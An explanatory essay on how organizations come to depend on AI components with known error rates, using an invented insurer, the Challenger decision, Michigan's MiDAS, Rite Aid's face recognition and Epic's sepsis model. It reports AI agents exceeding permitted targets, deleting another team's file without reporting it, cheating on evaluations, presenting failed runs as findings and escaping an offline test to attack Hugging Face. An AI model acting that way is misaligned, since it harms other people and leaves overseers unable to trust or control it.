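# How organizations come to depend on AI components they know are unreliable

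## What it means to depend on an unreliable AI component

Many kinds of organizations now give part of their work to machine-learning models, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One model drafts a doctor's notes after a consultation; another flags payments that look like money laundering. A *component* here is any model that does one part of a larger piece of work, alongside people and ordinary software, whether the organization built it or bought it. Such models make mistakes, and organizations often know this when they install them. Some then find that limiting or removing the model would be harder than they expected. To judge that difficulty in advance, an organization has to distinguish how unreliable a component is from how much the organization depends on it, since either can be high while the other is low.

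### Known unreliability

An error counts as known once the component's maker, outside testers or the organization's own staff have measured or reported it. These groups do not all know about the same errors.

Makers of AI components mostly disclose in general terms that their products are unreliable. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT for individuals, warn that "Output may not always be accurate" and advise against relying on it as a sole source of truth. The company's *Business Terms* make the customer solely responsible for checking the model's output and do not promise that it will be accurate. A buyer cannot learn from such general warnings how often the model will misread an invoice. Makers do sometimes publish a rate. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a test of whether a model that meets a hard or impossible task goes beyond the targets it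 has permission to touch. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in live use, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the new model in none. Anyone still using the older model could learn from that page how often it had overstepped in the test.

Outside tests can measure how unreliable AI components are at a particular job. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, gave the makers of AI scribes (systems that turn a recorded consultation into a medical note) the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals graded the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the results for the 20 systems that the agency went on to approve. Nine fabricated information, in some cases a finding of "no masses" that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one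 the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and every system made some kind of error. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the marks, and systems did not need a minimum accuracy score to pass. Two recordings are a very small sample. The makers also ran them out of the graders' sight and, as the auditor points out, could have run each one several times, so the real error rates may well be higher.

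Staff learn about errors through their work. A clerk who gets a claim back from the wrong department sees a failure that testing may not have covered, but never hears of the failures that nobody catches. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 AI users in which unreliability, including the burden of checking, was the most frequent concern about AI. The survey measured concern, so its results can't be converted into an error rate.

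An average error rate doesn't show whether an AI component fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software), divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad a failure can get. To measure consistency, a tester runs each task several times, takes the share of successes *p*, scores the task (2*p* − 1)², and averages the scores over all tasks. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at every task has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 0. A model that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1. An organization can work around the consistent model by sending the tasks it always fails to a person, provided it can tell which they are. It can't do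 this when failures are random, because any task might fail. Across 15 models, the same researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those models are older than the ones on sale at the end of 2026, but the difference between capability and reliability doesn't depend on any particular model.

An unreliable component can still be a good choice if the alternatives are worse. No AI scribe on Ontario's approved list got through testing without errors. But the tests covered only the vendors' systems, so they don't show whether a scribe's notes are any worse than those a tired doctor types at the end of the day.

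### Dependence

How often an organization uses an AI component is a poor guide to how much it depends on that component. Every employee may use the same drafting assistant daily, yet the firm could replace it with a rival product over a weekend. A model that runs once a month to prepare a set of accounts may be irreplaceable if the only person who knew how to prepare them has retired. Constant use is close to what people ordinarily mean by dependence, and it may be a sensible way to think about a person's habits. Young adults who took part in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) named chronic use, along with efficiency and delegation, as things that make a person dependent on a chatbot, and the dependent participants reported using chatbots significantly more often.

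*Dependence* is therefore the loss an organization would suffer if it had to remove the component:

**dependence = value of the work with the component − value of the work with the best fallback + one-time cost of changing over**

A *fallback* is whatever would do the work if the component stopped, such as staff, older software or another model. The values of the component and the fallback are both net of the cost of running, checking and correcting the work. Both must cover the same stated period, such as a year, so that the difference between them can be added to a one-time cost. If no fallback exists, the value of leaving the work undone is used instead, and this can be far below zero where the law requires the work.

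Under this definition, dependence can be positive even when the fallback is worth more than the component, because switching would cost more than the improvement would bring in. An organization in that position knows of a better option but reasonably keeps the component it has.

European Union financial regulation already separates use from dependence in much this way. It requires financial firms to keep a register of the outside technology services they rely on. One part of the register records what a firm spends on each supplier each year. For services that support a critical or important function, the firm must record elsewhere how easily it could replace the supplier, how hard it would be to take the work back in-house, whether it has an exit plan, and how stopping the service would affect it. If a firm rates a supplier as impossible or very complex to replace, it must state whether this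 is because there is no real alternative, because migration would be too costly or risky, or both. The absence of an alternative corresponds to a low fallback value, and costly migration to a high cost of changing over. However, the register grades dependence without putting a money value on it, and firms may answer "assessment not performed" when asked about the effect of stopping a service.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, offers a similar scheme for AI in British financial firms, rating separately how critical and how replaceable a component is. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, and irreducible if nothing else could support the service. The classes are qualitative, and Shelby leaves a numerical score to future work.

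### Why dependence changes over time

After an organization installs a component, the value of the fallback and the cost of switching to it both change, even if nobody modifies the component.

The fallback tends to lose value through neglect. People who no longer do a task get slower at it, and some of them leave. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that replace staff with AI also lose the ability to diagnose unfamiliar failures and to train the next generation of practitioners, and that neither loss shows in daily output while things go well. Shelby gives the example of a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The assistant is critical, but the firm can do without it for a while because it still has a staffed contact centre that could take the calls. The danger is that the firm will be tempted to cut the contact centre because the assistant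 is working. In Shelby's words, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Dependence can also fall without any effort by the organization, because the best fallback improves when a competing supplier brings out a better or cheaper model.

Replacing the component usually gets harder as people build around it. They adjust their instructions to its quirks and write other software that expects its output in a certain form. Engineers can make replacement easier by placing a common interface between the model and everything that uses it, as Shelby recommends, but building one takes extra effort when the direct connection already works.

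Work that an organization puts off in this way is *technical debt*, the future work created by a quick solution that someone must later maintain or redo. The programmer Cunningham (1992) introduced the metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on software for managers of short-term investments. A team takes on debt when it ships its first version of some code, and repays it by promptly rewriting that code. Until then, every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. Cunningham accepted a little debt but warned that debt left unrepaid could bring an entire engineering organization to a standstill. *Managing Technical Debt* later extended the term beyond first-time code and allowed that the reasons for taking on debt are not all bad. The software developer Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, warns that the comparison to a financial loan can mislead, because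 a team that neglects quality to deliver sooner may find within weeks that the neglect no longer speeds up delivery. Fowler also finds it useful to ask whether a team took on its debt deliberately, and whether that was prudent or reckless. Machine learning adds its own sources of debt, such as teams that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing.

*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) distinguishes technical debt from the recurring cost of running a system that may act differently in response to the same request. The organization pays for monitoring, repeated attempts, people to handle doubtful cases, and new tests whenever the model or its instructions change. It can pay down technical debt, but this recurring cost may shrink without disappearing. The paper illustrates the distinction with a simulated accounts-payable process,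 so it offers a way to account for the two burdens more than evidence of how large either is in practice.

The recurring cost and the debt affect dependence in opposite ways. The recurring cost lowers the value of the work done with the component, which makes the organization *less* dependent on it, at least if the fallback does not carry the same cost. Debt that ties the work closely to one model or supplier raises the cost of switching, which makes the organization more dependent. The two effects are not fully separate, since Hydari and colleagues also expect debt to increase the recurring cost.

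### Restrictions

A *restriction* is any limit placed on a component already in use. The organization itself, a supplier or a regulator may impose it.

The mildest kind is an added safeguard, which keeps the component in use but adds a check. Doctors in Ontario, for instance, had guidelines telling them to review what an AI scribe wrote, but they did not have to confirm in the system that they had done so. The auditor recommended making this confirmation compulsory. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy institute, reports that the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations.

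A limit on use goes further by removing the component from some tasks but not others. OpenAI's terms for individuals bar users from relying on output about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as credit, insurance or medical decisions. This rule applies from the first day, so it is not a restriction in the sense used here, but a company that adopted the same rule after a year of such use would be imposing one.

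*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the model, which is possible only if somebody kept that version. Shelby notes that when a firm uses a model through a supplier's interface, the version may change without notice. *Withdrawal*, the strongest restriction, ends access to the model. A supplier can also impose it. OpenAI's business terms allow the company to suspend a customer's access if the law requires it or to prevent a credible risk of harm, and the company commits only to "reasonable efforts" to give notice.

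The order of restrictions from mild to strong is only rough. Having a person reread every output may well cost more than returning to last month's version. But an organization can always respond to a milder restriction by giving up the component, so no restriction should cost it more than withdrawal with the same notice. The cost of withdrawal is the organization's dependence on the component.

The authority to restrict an AI component can be of little use in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organizations that keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it harder and harder to intervene because they lack a workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, and points to independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures, which either keep the fallback useful or make it easier to switch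 to.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, and twelve clerks send each one to the department that handles that type of claim. A model could do this instead, and the insurer knows the error rates of both the clerks and the model before it decides which to use.

| | Clerks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sorting one claim | $6.00 | $0.50 |
| Share of claims misrouted | 2% | 4% |
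| Cost to the insurer of each misrouted claim | $40 | $40 |

The $40 covers only the insurer's own loss, such as the staff time spent finding the claim and sending it on. It excludes *external harm*, meaning damage from an error to people outside the organization using the component, such as a claimant who waits longer for a payout. The figures also exclude the cost of changing over, which will depend on how many of the twelve clerks still work there if the insurer ever wants to change back.

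## Why organizations adopt components with known errors

### The insurer's decision

To compare the clerks with the model, the insurer adds the average cost of errors to the cost of sorting a claim.

**clerks: $6.00 + 0.02 × $40 = $6.80 per claim**

**model: $0.50 + 0.04 × $40 = $2.10 per claim**

The model is $4.70 cheaper per claim, so an insurer that handles 10,000 claims a month saves $47,000 a month by adopting it. The number of misrouted claims doubles, from 200 a month to 400. The manager who signs the contract can know about the 4% error rate and still be right to sign, as far as the insurer's own money is concerned. The model would save the insurer money at any error rate below 15.75%, almost eight times the clerks' rate, because wages cost the insurer so much more than errors do.

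This sum leaves out the claimants. Suppose each misrouted claim also costs the claimant an amount *h*, such as the interest on money borrowed while the payout is late. The model misroutes 200 more claims a month than the clerks did, so it adds 200 × *h* of external harm. The insurer and the claimants, taken together, lose from the change when

**200 × *h* > $47,000, that is, when *h* > $235**

If *h* is $300, the insurer still gains $47,000 a month, but claimants lose an extra $60,000. The $235 threshold includes the clerks' whole wage as a saving to society, which is right only if they find other work worth as much. Otherwise, the threshold is lower.

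The insurer has no financial reason to find out what *h* is. A claimant has already bought the policy, can't take the claim to a competitor, and may never learn why the money came late. The harm would affect the insurer's finances only through something like a fine, a legal duty to compensate for delay, or a loss of customers at renewal. If the insurer had to pay the claimant $300 for each misrouted claim, the clerks would be cheaper, at $12.80 a claim against $14.10.

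The calculation also assumes that both error rates are known, but buyers rarely have a figure as firm as 4%. Formal models of adoption under uncertainty include the value of waiting to learn more.

### What buyers can learn about reliability

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Graders mark each result against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is still a failure, because someone has to find and fix each fault. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the employee standard on any task.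 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer who chose by the index would have thought them about equal.

Some of the faults are hard to spot. In the October round, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's tasks come from one small research organization, so the scores may not carry over to other work, such as claims handling.

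An agent can also complete a task by improper means. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates varied greatly between models in December 2026.

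| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can separate the best models from the worst but can't rank the leaders reliably. The order also depends on the type of failure. Google's newest models were among the strongest in a different Gray Swan test, which measured resistance to instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

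*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested whether 18 models could consistently answer questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

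That drop is roughly what chance alone would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If the errors had clustered in a few families, the consistent score would have stayed much closer to 97%. The top five models also succeeded at least once in every family. A buyer would find such scattered failures hard to work around, although it could keep people on work that involves pictures, since questions that depend on seeing accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The overall error rates probably overstate what a buyer would meet on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

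To get its 4% error rate, which none of these results could supply, the insurer would have to run old claims through the model and compare each output with the department that eventually handled the claim. Two thousand claims would be enough to estimate that rate to within about one percentage point.

### Surveys of use and trust

Surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it much. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys software developers every year. According to The Decoder, 84% of respondents in 2025 used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to about a third. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar pattern among the general public. Of more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries, 66% used AI regularly and 46%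 were willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes.

The latest figures fit this picture less well. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents expressed some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before by the company's own count. Much of that increase may come from a change in the answer options, most of which now attach a condition to trust. The most popular, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose that answer in 2026 without having changed their mind. Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions. Developers' use of the tools looks consistent with this caution. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026)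 reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, while 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

Such surveys can't show that organizations knowingly adopt unreliable components. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers in general. They also answer as individuals, and the person who distrusts a tool may not be the one who bought it. Using a tool one distrusts can also make sense if checking its output takes less time than doing the work. The insurer's calculation includes an error rate and a cost per error, but not trust. To find out whether an organization went ahead despite warnings, one has to look at who in it received which warning, and when.

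### How an accepted error becomes the standard

The insurer accepts its 4% in one calculated decision, but organizations can also drift into accepting failures they would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

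Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers officially recorded the damage as a risk, investigated it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable because the ring had burned less than it could safely stand and a second ring sat behind it. NASA launched again, and the shuttle came back. From then on, engineers judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted rather than against the original design, which allowed none. They followed the same procedure when they found worse damage on later flights. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the company's managers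 withdrew the advice.

In Vaughan's reading, the managers who approved the Challenger launch mostly followed the rules, and the risk looked normal to them because they had approved each small step towards it. The popular account instead has them knowingly gambling with lives to keep to a schedule. Their mistake was to infer too much from past success. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. But if every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, 24 safe returns in a row would still happen about 8% of the time, so the record could not rule out even a risk that high.

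Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as dependable even though it is unpredictable and attackers can manipulate it. Each time an agent acts without supervision and nothing bad happens, the company has a reason to supervise less. Eventually it mistakes the absence of a successful attack for security.

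The analogy works well for attacks on agents, which may be rare and very damaging, as shuttle disasters were. A quiet year is little guide to what the next attacker will try. The analogy works less well for the insurer, because its 400 errors a month show exactly how often the model fails. Deviance would become normal there if the error rate crept up to 6%, no scandal followed, and managers started to treat 6% as usual.

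NASA also had a written standard to deviate from, which many buyers of AI lack. Ontario's purchasing agency set no minimum accuracy score for its AI scribes, so no error rate could have counted as a breach. Rehberger also draws on public incidents and vendors' own warnings, whereas Vaughan reconstructed years of decisions from NASA's internal records. The essay therefore offers a plausible hypothesis about what happens inside companies, which someone with access to their records would have to test. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The field as a whole therefore no longer has a clean record, but a company with no incidents of its own could still draw the wrong lesson from their absence.

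### Michigan's fraud system and Rite Aid's cameras

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraud. When a claimant's information did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system determined that they had committed fraud, and no employee had to review the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Federal court rulings describe a process that followed fixed rules, so MiDAS was largely rule-based software and mostly falls outside the definition of a component used here. The case is still relevant because the agency's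 response to warnings did not depend on the technology.

The people the system wrongly accused were the first to know about its errors. Some appealed, and judges overturned findings. In April 2015 claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and in May two University of Michigan academics, Steve Gray and Luke Shaefer, wrote to the US Department of Labor about the problem. The state agency ended fully automated findings that August, 22 months after starting them, and only later measured how often they had been wrong. A review that became public in December 2016 found that 93% of 22,427 automated findings were wrong. A larger count in 2017 found errors in 85% of about 40,000 automated findings and 44% of some 22,600 in which an employee had played a part. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a claimants' lawsuit.

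So officials did not know that the system was 93% wrong while they were running it. But the complaints, lost appeals and then a lawsuit gave them enough reason to pull a few hundred files and count the errors. They had less incentive to count than the insurer does, because a misrouted claim costs the insurer $40, whereas a false finding of fraud brought Michigan money in penalties.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to alert staff when a suspected shoplifter came in. According to a December 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy or ask about it before installing it, even though one supplier expressly declined in its contract to promise that the technology was accurate. After a pilot, an internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed the reaction of the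 media and customers as the only risk. Store employees were getting false alerts. Within five days, the system reported the same person over 900 times in more than 130 stores across the country. In one store, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

There was also public evidence. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many facial recognition programs produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, often 10 to 100 times as many. Rite Aid switched its system off in mid-2020. The claims about Rite Aid are the commission's allegations. The company disputed them, saying they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, but it accepted a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years.

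The Michigan and Rite Aid cases differ somewhat from the one Vaughan described, in which NASA's engineers examined the O-rings after each flight and argued about what they saw. Michigan did not measure its error rate until it had stopped making automated findings, and Rite Aid, according to the Federal Trade Commission, had no procedure for tracking false matches. The people who received warnings had no error rate to compare them with, and in both cases the errors mainly harmed people outside the organization.

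### The defence of adoption

The alternative to an unreliable component is often an unreliable person, as Michigan's 44% error rate with employees involved suggests. Grading is one of the better-studied examples, and *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams that an AI system conducts by chat, collects some of the evidence. In one study, 28 graders who marked student programs using the same marking scheme showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when they regraded their own work. In a British clinical examination for doctors, the strictness of the examiner alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. An organization that rejects a model for making mistakes, without giving its staff the same test, may be choosing the less reliable of the two.

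A model's errors can also be easier to correct than those of 28 graders who each err differently, because staff can correct a recurring error for everyone it affected. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a course in which an AI examiner questioned 247 students about their programs in 546 sittings and recorded grades without prior staff review. The model cost at most $1.37 a sitting on average, or about $750 in all. Human examiners would have spent about 146 hours on the sittings alone, while running the system took a teaching assistant about 40 hours over the semester, plus two to three hours per exercise to review the topics. Students filed 23 appeals, 13 of which came from one recurring error that staff corrected for every affected student.

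This advantage depends on somebody reporting the error. Students have no reason to appeal a grade that is too high, so the number of mistakes can't be inferred from the 23 appeals. In Michigan, where many people never saw the questionnaire, the same error was repeated for almost two years and affected tens of thousands of people.

The other part of the defence is that models improve quickly. If the insurer's model reached a 2% error rate, it would misroute no more claims than the clerks do, and the objection about external harm would no longer apply, however large *h* was. Models have already crossed a similar threshold on some tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from Epoch's tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

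But a new version does not reliably do better at a particular organization's work. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. In November the next Claude model scored 17 points higher, and OpenAI's next model scored 65% again. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but a buyer counting on progress would have got it from only one of the two suppliers. More capable models do not necessarily cheat less, either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, and according to CyberScoop a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to how capable it was. The institute's researchers suspect that training methods are the cause. That would fit OpenAI's own test, in which the newer model no longer overstepped, since a developer that tries to train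 the behavior away may succeed. The insurer can't tell from outside whether its supplier is working on the errors that matter to it. If it adopts the model at a 4% error rate because it expects 2% within a year, it should record that expectation and retest when the year is up. Otherwise it will have no standard for judging whether the model has improved as expected.

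## Measuring how fast and how deeply a component has spread

An adoption rate counts all organizations that use a component equally, whether losing it would disrupt them within an hour or not at all. To judge dependence, one also needs to know what share of an organization's work passes through the component and how long that work could continue without it.

### Time until the work fails

The share of work that goes through a component is usually easy to measure, and it is the most work that could stop at once if the component failed. But it doesn't show how easily people could take that work back. The insurer would send all 10,000 claims a month through its model whether it had dismissed its twelve clerks or moved them to other jobs in the company.

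The time for which the work can continue is a better sign of dependence because it takes account of the fallback. Suppose every claim must reach a department within three working days, and the clerks who remain when the model stops can sort a fraction *c* of the claims that arrive. After *T* days they have worked through the claims from the first *cT* days, so the next claim in the pile has been waiting for *T* − *cT* days. The insurer misses its deadline for the first time when that wait reaches the limit *D*, which happens at

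**T = D / (1 − c)**

| Clerks still available | Share of claims they can sort | Working days until the first late claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 4 |
| 6 | 50% | 6 |
| 9 | 75% | 12 |
| 12 | 100% | no limit |

In every row, the insurer counts as one user of AI and the model handles all of the claims. Only the last column changes. The figures are optimistic because they assume the clerks can drop their other work at once and sort as fast as they used to. *T* also shows only when losses begin. An insurer that pays a small penalty for each late claim may reach that point quickly without being very dependent on the model financially.

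### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau publishes the most frequent official count of AI use by US businesses, from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the bureau questions about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business answers once in twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The results represent all US businesses that have employees, except farms (Newsroom America, 2026, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data*). In the survey covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of these businesses had used AI in at least one business function, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Both figures come from a table that the consultancy Kent Applied keeps in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

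Changes in the survey's wording make longer comparisons harder. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that the share answering yes to that question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about any business function. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence (SI)" and explained in the question that this was the new name for AI. That change seems to have made little difference, since the share was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% in the first with the new.

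Businesses' plans have predicted the pace of AI adoption fairly well. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The actual share was slightly higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that expectations at the start of 2025 also proved about right by that June.

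This survey counts a business where one person asked a chatbot for a slogan the same as a bank that screens every payment with a model. Weighting firms by their number of employees helps a little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% with this weighting. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most commonly sales and marketing. By October 2026, according to Willison's averages, about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50.

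Other surveys give very different numbers for much the same period because they measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

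The best hint about fallbacks in these surveys comes from a question about jobs. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of US businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. So most businesses still have roughly the staff they had before, though the total doesn't show whether anyone still does the tasks a model took over. The few that have cut jobs are probably the ones to check for lost fallbacks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that reductions were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it.

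### The Epic sepsis model

A model can be in use at hundreds of organizations before anyone outside its maker knows how well it works. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is hard to recognize early. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model by June 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients.

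The usual measure of such a model is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

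At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the 6,971 flagged stays, 843 (12%) involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. This last figure is the most relevant to dependence because it compares the model with the doctors who would carry on without it. By this measure, a hospital that switched the model off would have lost 183 useful warnings and spared its staff more than 6,000 false ones.

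Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model did about as well as chance before doctors had ordered tests or treatment.

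Epic objected in 2021 that the researchers had skipped the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals need to do before deployment, Tech Brew (2021) reported. Epic had already begun developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. It released the replacement in August 2022 with a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

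STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the original sepsis model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. Yet more than 100 health care organizations were still using it in August 2025, three years after its replacement appeared. Another 95, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version. Epic supplied these counts for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems.

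The new version did better everywhere, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still produces many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at three Boston-area hospitals without training it on local data. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately, which is closer to what a doctor faces through a shift. Judged that way, it produced about 24 false alerts for each true one.

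The best way to compare the two versions would have been to run both silently, with no alerts reaching staff. Wong and colleagues write that this was not feasible because the hospitals were "dependent on these models for clinical care". That is a strong claim, given how little the original version had added at Michigan. "Dependent" may mean that care would have suffered without alerts, or only that nobody wanted to take responsibility for turning them off, and the study can't distinguish the two. The Boston hospitals could test the new version silently because its scores did not yet reach their doctors.

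### AI note-taking

Doctors took up AI transcription even faster. OpenAI released its speech-to-text model Whisper in September 2022 and advised against using it in high-risk settings. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested it on short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent story. They were more common for speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer.

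In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems were using a note-taking product that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, so the 1% figure may not apply to its product. But the company deleted the original recordings, so a doctor who later doubted a sentence could not check it against the audio.

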